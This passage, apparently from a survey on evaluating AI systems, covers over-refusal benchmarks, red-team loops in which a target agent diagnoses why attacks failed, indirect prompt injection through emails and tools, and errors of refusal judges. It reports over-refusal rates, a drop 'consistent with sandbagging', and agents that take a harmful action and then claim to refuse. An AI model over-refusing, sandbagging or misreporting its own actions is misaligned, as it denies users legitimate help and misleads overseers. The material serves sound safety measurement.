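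The three models date from 2024, and later ones have not consistently become more permissive in this field. Anthropic reports that in its cybersecurity tests for the coding tool Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones.

### Over-refusal in current models

The best recent comparison comes from the preparatory work for a study of persuasion, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). Jordan sent the prompts of ten public benchmarks to six models in August 2026. A response counted as a refusal only if two judges from other companies agreed that it was one. The table shows the results on four sets of supposedly harmless prompts, including the newer benchmark FalseReject. The figures include only refusals that the model wrote itself, except in the second row.

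| Model | XSTest | EVOREFUSE | OR-Bench (hard) | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, blocked by a classifier | 1.2% | 10.1% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 11.9% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 5.7% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 11.2% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 5.0% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 2.7% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

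XSTest no longer separates the models, because they answer nearly all of it. On EVOREFUSE, the models give written refusals to at most 12% of prompts, which was the lowest rate in 2025. The two studies recognised refusals differently, but that can't account for a change this large. Part of the decline may come from developers training on public benchmarks. If so, a fresh search would be more informative than an old list of prompts. The higher rates on OR-Bench are difficult to interpret, because volunteers in the ORFuzz study considered about half of its hard subset toxic.

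The tester has to record which component refused, because a test generator that rewarded every refusal equally on Opus 5 would mostly be testing a separate classifier, not the model. Anthropic describes Opus 5's over-refusal rate on harmless requests as among the lowest of any recent model, and Jordan's figures for written refusals fit that description. But the model and the classifier together refused 23.6% of the OR-Bench prompts, and the classifier was responsible for nearly three quarters of those refusals. Classifiers blocked far fewer prompts on the other five models.

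Some of these blocks are deliberate. Anthropic states that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers will still block some harmless uses because the model's greater abilities call for a wider safety margin. The classifiers block harmless uses less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. The tester can report these blocks as over-refusals, but the developer may decide to accept them.

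Jordan also sent each refused prompt from the harmless sets to the same model four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of the prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers. These shares depend heavily on the rule for counting responses that the judges disagreed on. For GPT-5.6 Sol, other reasonable rules gave shares from 1.1% to 29.1%. Even so, most refusals were stable, so a few repeats are usually enough to confirm that a refusal wasn't due to chance.

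A low refusal rate can also mean that a model fails to recognise danger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 47 groups of three matched biology prompts. The prompts in each group describe the same protein-design task, but the protein comes from humans in the first, a dangerous pathogen in the second, and a more tightly controlled pathogen or a toxin in the third. Refusal rates across the 19 models tested in May 2026 ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

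Youden's J, the refusal rate on the third version minus the rate on the first, measures how well each model distinguishes the versions. A model that refuses 95% of both has a J of zero, as does one that refuses neither. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than its earlier versions' J, and it was no better at recognising the riskiest prompts.

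J rises when a model refuses the third version, even though those prompts also describe legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 separate prompts with a clearly harmful aim, which any well-trained model should refuse. Eight models refused at least 95% of the attempts, and three refused only one attempt in 75. For those three, a low refusal rate on the harmless prompts is weak evidence that they judge risk well.

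## Red-team testing: asking the target why an attempt failed

Red-team testing is a search for inputs that make an AI system behave in ways its developer intends to prevent. It looks for the opposite fault to over-refusal, so a refusal is usually the right response, and an attempt succeeds when the target misbehaves. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. After an unsuccessful attempt, the test generator has to decide what to change, and it can ask the target for advice.

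### From independent attempts to revised ones

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to test another. The test generator wrote half a million questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. The generator drew each question independently, so no answer affected the next question.

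Perez and colleagues also trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the classifier's score. One version got offensive answers to more than 40% of its questions, but 78% of those questions contained the same word. Like RLCheck, it kept repeating what had worked.

A score tells the generator how well an attempt did but not what stopped it, much like a web service's status code without the error message. Many newer generators therefore use a language model that reads the target's response and revises the attempt. This loop has three roles:

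- The **judge** decides whether the attempt succeeded.
- The **critic** diagnoses why an unsuccessful attempt didn't work.
- The **proposer** writes the next attempt.

In bFuzzer, the parser's response served as both judge and critic because it showed that the input was wrong and where. The proposer only had to pick another byte. An AI system's refusal rarely shows what caused it, so finding the cause is a separate task.

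The preprint *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) tested who should explain why attempts against AI agents failed.

### A judge that checks what happened

The experiments used simulated environments from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the later study. The platform imitates more than 50 services, such as email, payment and customer-record systems, so an agent can act without affecting real accounts. The tester can reset each environment to a saved state before every attempt, so that earlier requests do not change the response to later ones.

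Each task has its own judge, a program that inspects the environment after the agent has finished and checks, for example, whether an unauthorised payment went through. This matters because an agent's text can contradict its actions. On two of the four software frameworks they tested, Chen and colleagues often saw agents carry out a harmful action and then refuse. A judge that read only the final message would have counted those cases as refusals.

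In direct tests, the user asks the agent for something harmful. In indirect tests, the user's request is legitimate, but a third party has placed instructions in material the agent uses, such as an email. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the harmful goals in plain words, almost none of the attempts succeeded. After a test generator optimised the attempts, between 18% and 60% succeeded, depending on the agent and the kind of test.

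### What the target's diagnosis added

Kang and colleagues compared three ways of assigning the critic and proposer roles. The same model served as critic, proposer and target each time, so an "outside" critic was a separate session of that model and differed in the information it had. The target's session still contained its instructions, the results of its tool calls and, where the system exposed it, its reasoning. An outside critic had only the record that the testing software passed on. When the target diagnosed an attempt and an outside session proposed the next one, only the diagnosis passed from the target's session to the outside one.

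| Diagnosis by | Next attempt by | Direct tests | Indirect tests | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside session | Outside session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target | Outside session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target | Target | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

The first two rows differ only in the source of the diagnosis. The target's own diagnosis raised overall success by 5.9 percentage points, and it helped more in indirect tests. This fits the explanation proposed by Kang and colleagues. An indirect attempt can end for many reasons, including a tool error, a missing file or a higher-priority instruction, and several of these can produce the same harmless final message. The target's session contains evidence of which one occurred.

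A second experiment removed only the reasoning from the target's context before asking for a diagnosis. The table shows how often later attempts succeeded.

| Target | Kind of test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Direct | 42% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Indirect | 31% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | Direct | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | Indirect | 82% | 67% |

Success fell by 6 to 17 points, so the reasoning contained something the proposer could use. This is the study's best evidence that the diagnosis draws on what happened during the attempt and isn't just generic advice.

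An outside critic that received the complete record, including the reasoning, might do just as well as the target, so this doesn't show that a model has special insight into its own behaviour. Kang and colleagues didn't report that comparison, which would show how much of the benefit comes from the information and how much from asking the target. The answer matters in practice because a developer can give any critic the full record, while a black-box tester often can't.

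### A useful diagnosis can be false

Kang and colleagues judged a diagnosis by whether later attempts succeeded. A false diagnosis can pass that test. Suppose an agent fails a task because a tool timed out, but its diagnosis is that an access rule blocked it. The proposer rewrites the attempt to deal with the rule, and the new attempt succeeds because the tool works this time.

The outside critic provides a partial control, since retries that follow its diagnoses can also succeed by chance. For a stricter control, the tester could give the proposer a diagnosis from a different failed attempt. If the success rate barely changed, the content of the diagnosis would matter little. To test whether a particular diagnosis is true, the tester could change only the factor it names and run the task several times from the same saved state, as in the controlled edits to the novelist's request.

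### Why the target proposed weaker attempts

The methods in the last two rows of the first table both use the target's diagnosis. When the target also had to write the next attempt, success fell by 17 points, and the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. An obvious explanation is that the target would describe what had stopped an attempt but would not write a better one.

Refusals may explain the drop better in some systems than in others. With GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw, an open agent framework, refusals rose from almost none to 84.0% of tasks, which could account for much of the drop. With the same model in OpenAI's own framework, the target refused in only 3.6% of tasks when it did both jobs, yet success in direct tests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in roughly 71% to 80% of tasks, whichever model did the proposing.

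Kang and colleagues describe the unexplained drop as consistent with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but make no claim about the model's intent. Several ordinary causes would produce the same drop. The outside proposer worked in a session set up for the job and received a history of earlier attempts. The target had to write its proposal at the end of a long conversation about something else, where a model can perform worse even if it has no objection to the goal. Researchers could check this by having the target revise an unsuccessful attempt at a harmless task at the end of a similar conversation. If those revisions were also weak, reluctance would be a poor explanation.

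### How far the numbers can be trusted

The target's diagnosis raised success rates for all three main systems in both kinds of test, by between 1.0 point (Gemini in direct tests) and 16.2 points (Gemini in indirect tests). It sometimes lowered them within narrower categories. In indirect telecom tests about refund rules, all three systems had lower success rates with the diagnosis, and GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw dropped from 61.9% to 28.6%.

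Some of the published figures also raise doubts:

- The preprint doesn't state the number of tasks per comparison, the number of attempts allowed or whether the results come from more than one run.
- The category results for telecom and for office workflows are identical down to the last digit, so one table is almost certainly a copy of the other.
- The largest gain in any domain, in direct workflow tests, was from 44.4% to 66.7%, and success fell to 22.2% when the target did both jobs. These are 4, 6 and 2 ninths, so the comparison may rest on as few as nine results.
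- The role assignments didn't always cover the same number of tasks. In one indirect telecom category, Gemini's rate rose from 25.0% to 65.2%. The second figure is 15 out of 23, but no whole number out of 23 gives 25.0%.

The last problem affects the system with the largest gain, so the 16.2 points for Gemini deserve particular caution.

Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the newer GPT-5.5 on a selected subset of tasks:

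| Framework and kind of test | Outside session does both | Target diagnoses, outside session proposes | Target does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, direct | 56.0% | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, indirect | 37.8% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw, direct | 57.4% | 64.7% | 62.3% |
| OpenClaw, indirect | 41.3% | 52.6% | 42.0% |

They write that the ordering carried over, but only the top-ranked setup kept its place. The target doing both the diagnosis and the proposals beat the outside pair in three of the four settings. Having the target make the proposals lowered the score by 2.4 to 10.6 points here, compared with 18.7 to 29.5 for GPT-5.1. The finding that the target's diagnosis is valuable therefore looks more robust than the finding that it is a weak proposer, which may depend heavily on the model.

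### Measured robustness depends on the test generator

A developer who tested these systems with the target in both roles would report an overall attack success rate of 46.2%, compared with 63.2% with an outside proposer. The targets are equally vulnerable in both cases because only the test generator has changed. If the developer then trained a model to refuse requests for red-team attempts, its attack success rate could fall further under the first method without the model becoming more resistant to attack.

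Other studies show even larger differences. Perez and colleagues measured 3.7% and more than 40% on one chatbot. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested agents based on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with indirect attacks. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing method succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new method that testers developed for this model succeeded 81%. The testers developed the new methods on some tasks and measured them on others, so the increase didn't come only from fitting the attempts to particular tasks.

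The number of attempts matters as well. If one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt at a goal has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is 72%. CAISI repeated its attempts at five goals 25 times, and average success rose from 57% to 80%. If every case had a 57% chance of success per attempt, the average would have risen to almost 100%. Nearly every attempt must therefore have failed in some cases, which can't be seen from the average alone.

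*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that the tester has to define first. The definition includes what counts as success, which harmful goals the tests represent, and conditions such as the tester's resources and how many attempts count towards one result. Two rates are comparable only if comparing their underlying probabilities makes sense and each rate measures its probability accurately. A one-attempt rate for one model and a best-of-25 rate for another fail the first requirement, however many tests the tester runs.

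By this standard, the study by Kang and colleagues can't be used to rank models. When an outside proposer used the target's diagnosis, 43.5% of direct tests succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85.5% against GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework. Gemini may be harder to attack, or the attempts against it may have been weaker because Gemini wrote them.

Using one fixed set of tests for every model removes this problem, but the results then depend on which model the tests were developed against. Chen and colleagues optimised their stored tests against an agent based on GPT-5.1 and kept those that succeeded, so for any other model the score measures how well the tests transfer. Only 17.7% of the indirect tests worked on GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, whereas generators that adapted to that system reached success rates of 41.3% to 52.6% in the later study. The two studies used different selections of tasks, which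 may explain part of the gap.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a public competition with more than 250,000 attempts. Attempts that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. This suggests that tests tuned on a weak model can make a strong one look safer than a determined attacker would find it. Participants found at least one successful attempt against each of the 13 models.

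A developer can do both, using a fixed set to compare versions and searching each new version for its own weaknesses. Reports of both results need to describe the generator and give the number of attempts. A rate of zero is evidence only about the kinds of input the generator produced.

### Using diagnoses to fix the target

Developers can use diagnoses to learn why an attempt failed, which determines whether the failure counts in the target's favour. An attempt that ends in a tool error provides no evidence about the target's safeguards, but it lowers the attack success rate as much as a sound refusal does.

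| Reason the attempt was unsuccessful | Did a safeguard work? | What the developer can do next |
|---|---|---|
| The model declined the request | Yes | Keep the test for future versions |
| An instruction from the developer took priority | Yes, if that instruction is always present | Repeat the test in other configurations |
| A tool returned an error | No | Repair the test and run it again |
| The agent never opened the relevant material | No | Record the goal as untested |

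The developer can confirm the last two reasons from the judge's records and the tool logs, without relying on the model's account. The first two are harder to verify, so the developer should test them with controlled changes before acting on them.

Successful attempts can be grouped too. Perez and colleagues sorted the 18,444 questions that had led to offensive answers into 100 clusters by similarity. In one cluster, the chatbot went along with questions that had an unethical premise. They suggested adding examples of a speaker rejecting such premises, either to its training data or to its instructions. They also listed phrases that often appeared in offensive answers and traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the training data. A developer could delete those copies before training the next version. Looking at the failures one at a time, a developer would probably have blocked individual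 answers without fixing the causes.

For agents, the fix may belong in the software around the model. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in two frameworks. Direct tests succeeded 58.8% of the time in OpenAI's framework and 38.6% in OpenClaw, while the share of ordinary tasks completed was nearly the same, at 80.5% and 78.5%. They suspect that some frameworks make agents more vulnerable by sending several tool calls at once, which leaves the model no chance to stop after the first. If many diagnoses point to the same step, the developer can add a check there, such as a confirmation before any payment.

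Developers shouldn't decide the order of repairs by the size of each group alone. The five goals in CAISI's repeated tests ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's files, and a rare success at the second can do far more damage than frequent success at the first. Developers should test each repair with attempts that weren't used to design it. They should also test it with ordinary tasks, because a change that blocks one group of failures can also make the agent refuse legitimate work.

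## How errors in recognising refusals affect the search and its results

SQLancer++ can record a rejected query without interpreting anything, because the database returns an error. An AI system returns text whether it complies with a request or declines it in ordinary language, so a person or a program has to read the text and decide what happened. A mistake in that judgment affects both the test generator's next choice and the final count of failures.

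### Recognising a refusal

The cheapest method is phrase matching, which looks for wording such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a typical version. It counts a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safety training, as successful if the response has at least ten characters, contains none of 30 refusal phrases and isn't a block or error from the provider. Because the check is free, the researchers could run it on about 215,000 responses. They also reported results from a language-model judge to check that their conclusions didn't depend on the method.

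Phrase matching misses some refusals and mistakes some answers for refusals. A model can decline with "Let's talk about something else", which contains none of the usual phrases. A longer list catches more refusals but also mislabels more answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 37 phrases that includes "never" and "is not". With that list, a complete answer to a geography question counts as a refusal if it mentions that Sydney is not the capital of Australia.

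The alternatives to phrase matching are a classifier trained on labelled responses, a general-purpose language model with written instructions, and a person. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-team testing and found classifiers in 39, language-model judges in 35, phrase matching in 14 and human labels in 13, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or left the decision to the judging model, so readers have to look up the tool to learn what counted as success.

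### Non-refusal, compliance and harm

A model that doesn't refuse a request may still fail to do what the user asked, or may do it harmlessly. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, a model agrees to give bomb-making instructions but then gives a recipe for a sauce. In another, a model asked for fake news writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. This is arguably compliance, but the headline could hardly mislead anyone.

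Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how much this matters. An earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for a technique that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent. They built an evaluator, StrongREJECT, in which a language model first decides whether the response is a refusal and then rates how specific and how convincing it is:

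$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that doesn't refuse and has ratings of 0.25 and 0.5 scores 0.375. A refusal scores 0, and so does a response that doesn't refuse but has no useful content.

Five people rated each of 1,361 responses on the same scale. On average, phrase matching scored the responses 0.484 higher than they did, and StrongREJECT scored them 0.012 higher. Phrase matching's ranking of 17 jailbreak techniques by effectiveness had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. A tester who relied on phrase matching would therefore have tended to prefer the weaker techniques.

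Souly and colleagues suspected that techniques which make a model less likely to refuse also make its answers worse. To test this without refusals affecting the results, they applied the techniques to forbidden requests put to Dolphin, a model trained without safety restrictions, and to harmless exam questions put to GPT-4o. In both cases, the techniques that had best prevented refusals elsewhere tended to produce the worst answers. A search that rewards any response without a refusal phrase may therefore favour prompts that make the target's answers worse.

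StrongREJECT still compares well with newer evaluators. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six evaluators' judgements with human labels on two datasets, using the same language model for the five that need one. StrongREJECT came second on both, with 89.5% and 93.0% accuracy. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, came first with 92.3% and 95.2%. The developers of JADES created the first dataset, but not the second.

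When real successes are rare, an evaluator can have high accuracy and still report many false ones. On the second dataset, the evaluator from the JailbreakBench benchmark was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real. Only 73 of the 330 responses were successes, so labelling every response a failure would have been 78% accurate.

### Eight evaluators on the same responses

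Wan and colleagues measured this problem in a setting where successes were even rarer. They applied two attack methods to 520 harmful requests from a public dataset and tested them on two models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which gave 2,080 responses. Eight evaluators from the reviewed papers judged the same responses. Wan also labelled the 1,040 responses from one of the attack methods by hand and counted 48 successes. The table compares the judgements of six of the evaluators with those labels.

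| Evaluator | Missed successes | False successes | Reported successes | Share of reports that were correct | Share of the 48 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 68 | 60% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's safety classifier) | 3 | 20 | 65 | 69% | 94% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 | 82% | 56% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 58 | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, scale from 1 to 5, no stated criteria | 16 | 16 | 48 | 67% | 67% |
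| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 9 | 8 | 47 | 83% | 81% |

Phrase matching found 41 of the 48 successes but also reported 27 that weren't real, so about 60% of its 68 reports were correct. The HarmBench classifier was correct in 27 of its 33 reports but missed almost half of the successes. OpenAI Moderation, a general content filter, was correct in only 13 of its 58 reports. Its overall accuracy was still 92%, but an evaluator that never reported a success would have reached 95%.

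With the scale and no criteria, GPT-4o reported 48 successes, the same number as the human labels, but 16 of them were false and it missed 16 real ones. The attack success rate was therefore correct, but these errors would still mislead a search, which has to know which inputs worked. The rate also depended on the cutoff, falling from 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes to 1.3% when only the maximum score did.

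The choice of evaluator can also change which model appears safer. According to the human labels, 4.2% of the attempts succeeded on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier reported 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation reported 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 Llama 3 responses to misinformation requests. OpenAI Moderation checks only the response, and it flagged 32 Llama 3 responses that phrase matching identified as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

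All these figures rest on one annotator's judgement. Wan wrote the labelling rule after a trial run and fixed it before labelling the final responses, but someone else might label some responses differently, and Wan and colleagues don't treat the labels as ground truth. The target models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models that give partial answers instead of outright refusals may well be harder to judge.

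The share of reported successes that are correct also depends on how often the target fails. If half of the responses had been real successes, 97% of those reported by phrase matching would have been correct at the same error rates. False successes therefore make up a larger share of the reports as models become safer, even if the evaluator's error rates stay the same.

### How a search collects the judge's mistakes

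Suppose a target never fails in the way the tester is looking for, and the judge wrongly reports a success for 2% of its responses. This is about the rate of Llama Guard 3 in the study by Wan and colleagues (20 of 992 unsuccessful attempts). If the tester makes 100 independent attempts at one goal, the chance of at least one false success is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

A tester who pursues 50 such goals and counts each as achieved after the first reported success can expect to report about 43 successes, all of them false. In practice, a judge's mistakes tend to cluster on certain topics or styles, so some goals would produce many false successes and others none.

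This happens even if the test generator picks its inputs at random. A guided search can make the problem worse because it creates variants of the inputs that seemed to work. Suppose 1,000 random inputs lead to 10 real successes and 20 false ones, and the generator makes ten variants of each. If 30% of the variants of real successes work, and the judge wrongly counts 60% of the variants of false ones as successes, the next round has 30 real successes and 120 false ones. The share of real successes falls from a third to a fifth. If the two rates were equal, the share would stay at a third.

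False successes can be much easier to repeat than real ones, because repeating a real success requires the model to make an unusual mistake again. A judge that flags refusals mentioning bombs, as OpenAI Moderation did, will probably flag the next such refusal too, and a well-trained model produces one almost every time.

In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts, Mikayel Samvelyan recalls this problem from the development of Rainbow Teaming, a system that searches for varied red-team prompts. The first version favoured prompts whose responses a classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. The search found text so unusual that the classifier began to label safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. The team switched to a judge that makes comparisons instead of assigning scores, which was harder to fool. The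 account gives no figures for either version.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares five attack methods. One of them, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly different attempts at each goal and picks the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false successes. With several of the methods, later attempts were no more harmful than earlier ones according to human labels, although the search was meant to improve them.

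The paper's main claim, that judges do little better than chance, applies to a difficult selection of responses. People labelled only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged, so the selection included few ordinary refusals, which most judges recognise easily.

The same mechanism affects systems that generate several answers, remove those that a safety filter rejects and choose the highest-scoring of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that unsafe answers can get past the filter, and that choosing by score can then make them more common in the final output.

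Missed successes also distort a search. If a generator had used the HarmBench classifier on Llama 3, it would have discarded most of the inputs that led to misinformation and turned to other topics. Its final report might then have shown no misinformation problem, and longer runs wouldn't have helped. OR-Judge can distort ORFuzz's search for over-refusals both by missing real cases and by reporting false ones.

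### Checking reported successes

Using a second judge for the final count helps only if it makes different mistakes from the one that guided the search. Chouldechova and colleagues tried a second judge in an experiment that drew many responses to each request and kept the best one. When a separate model chose the response, the success rate was only modestly lower than when the final judge also made the choice. The two models had the same kind of training, on different samples from the same source, so they may have shared many errors. A program that checks what an agent did, like the one Kang and colleagues used, is more independent where one is available.

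The tester can also limit what the judge sees. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. The first model began adding comments naming skills the code didn't use, and the second copied these into its labels. The researchers solved this by showing the second model only the code. A red-team judge needs the original goal and the target's response, but it doesn't need the generator's wording, which may have misled the target.

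Comparing the verdicts of several evaluators can help a tester decide which responses a person should read. In the study by Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and the remaining 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes. Llama Guard 3, one of the eight, missed only three successes, so the 918 responses that all eight rejected can't have contained more than three. A person who read only the disputed responses and the ten that all eight accepted would have read about an eighth of the total and found at least 45 successes.

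Agreement between judges is weaker evidence that they are right when they tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found harmful goals on which its judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on responses that all the others had misjudged. Averaging the judges' scores doesn't remove an error they all make, so the tester should also have people label a random sample of the responses on which the judges agreed.

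Human labels can also correct the overall success rate. If $\alpha$ is the true rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of unsuccessful attempts that it wrongly counts, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

$$A = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\alpha = \frac{A - f}{t - f}$$

For phrase matching in the Wan study, $t = 41/48$, $f = 27/992$ and $A = 68/1{,}040$, or 6.5%. The formula necessarily returns the true rate of 4.6%, because the error rates come from the same responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the share of reported successes that are real. This gives 3.9%, because it removes the false successes but doesn't add the missed ones.

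The correction works only if the error rates it uses hold for the target and the search. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected reported failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) therefore measures the evaluator's accuracy separately for each type of attack and adds an error bar to each success rate. It uses GPT-5.2 to check the evaluator's verdicts, so the error bars measure disagreement between automated judges and miss any errors they share.

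People should label new responses from the finished search, not the ones the tester used to improve the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge for a different task that agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to adjust it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

Repeated runs guard against the target's randomness, but the judge may misjudge the same kind of response each time, so repetition alone can't expose a false success. Collecting several reported successes for each goal helps more if they come from different inputs. If each independently has a 60% chance of being real, the chance that at least one of three is real is $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94%, but someone still has to read them to find out which are real.

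### How often users encounter a failure

Even with a perfect judge, the failure rate in a guided search doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter failures, because the search is designed to try inputs that are unusually likely to fail.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the chance that a given request produces the behaviour in question. If $p(x)$ is this probability for request $x$, and $D$ describes how often users send each request, the expected frequency in use is

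$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,]$$

Suppose 99.9% of users' requests each have a 0.01% chance of causing a failure, and the other 0.1% are unusual requests that each have a 50% chance. About 0.06% of users' requests will then cause failures, or 6 in 10,000. If a test generator learns to send the unusual kind 80% of the time, about 40% of its inputs will cause failures, which is more than 600 times the rate for users' requests.

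To estimate how often failures occur in real use, the tester needs a random sample of users' requests, with their privacy protected, and must judge every response, including the dull ones. The sample must be large because serious failures are rare. If 1,000 sampled requests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. On a service with a million requests a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day.

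Rare failures also make the judge's errors a bigger problem. Suppose the tester samples 100,000 requests and the judge flags 2,000 of the responses. People read 200 of the flagged responses and find 20 real failures, which suggests about 200 among all 2,000. They also read 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged responses and find none, but up to 0.3% of the unflagged responses, or almost 300, could still be failures. The failure rate could therefore be 0.2% or close to 0.5%, and most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged responses.

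Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small sample. They estimate the elicitation probability of each request, then extrapolate from the ten highest to the maximum among many more requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the maximum for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. In most of these experiments, they calculated the elicitation probabilities from the model's internal token probabilities. A black-box tester would usually have to run each request many times to estimate them.

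The method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as real users' requests. Jones and colleagues used requests written by a language model, so their results support the extrapolation but don't show that the forecasts hold for what real users send. Usage also changes over time, so a sample collected before a product's release may soon be out of date.

How rarely a failure occurs in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often attackers will trigger it, because attackers, like testers, search for inputs that cause failures and can repeat them. When a failure is so serious that one case is too many, a confirmed example from a guided search matters more than an average over ordinary requests. Chouldechova and colleagues accept the use of red-team testing to prove that a failure exists, which doesn't require a success rate.
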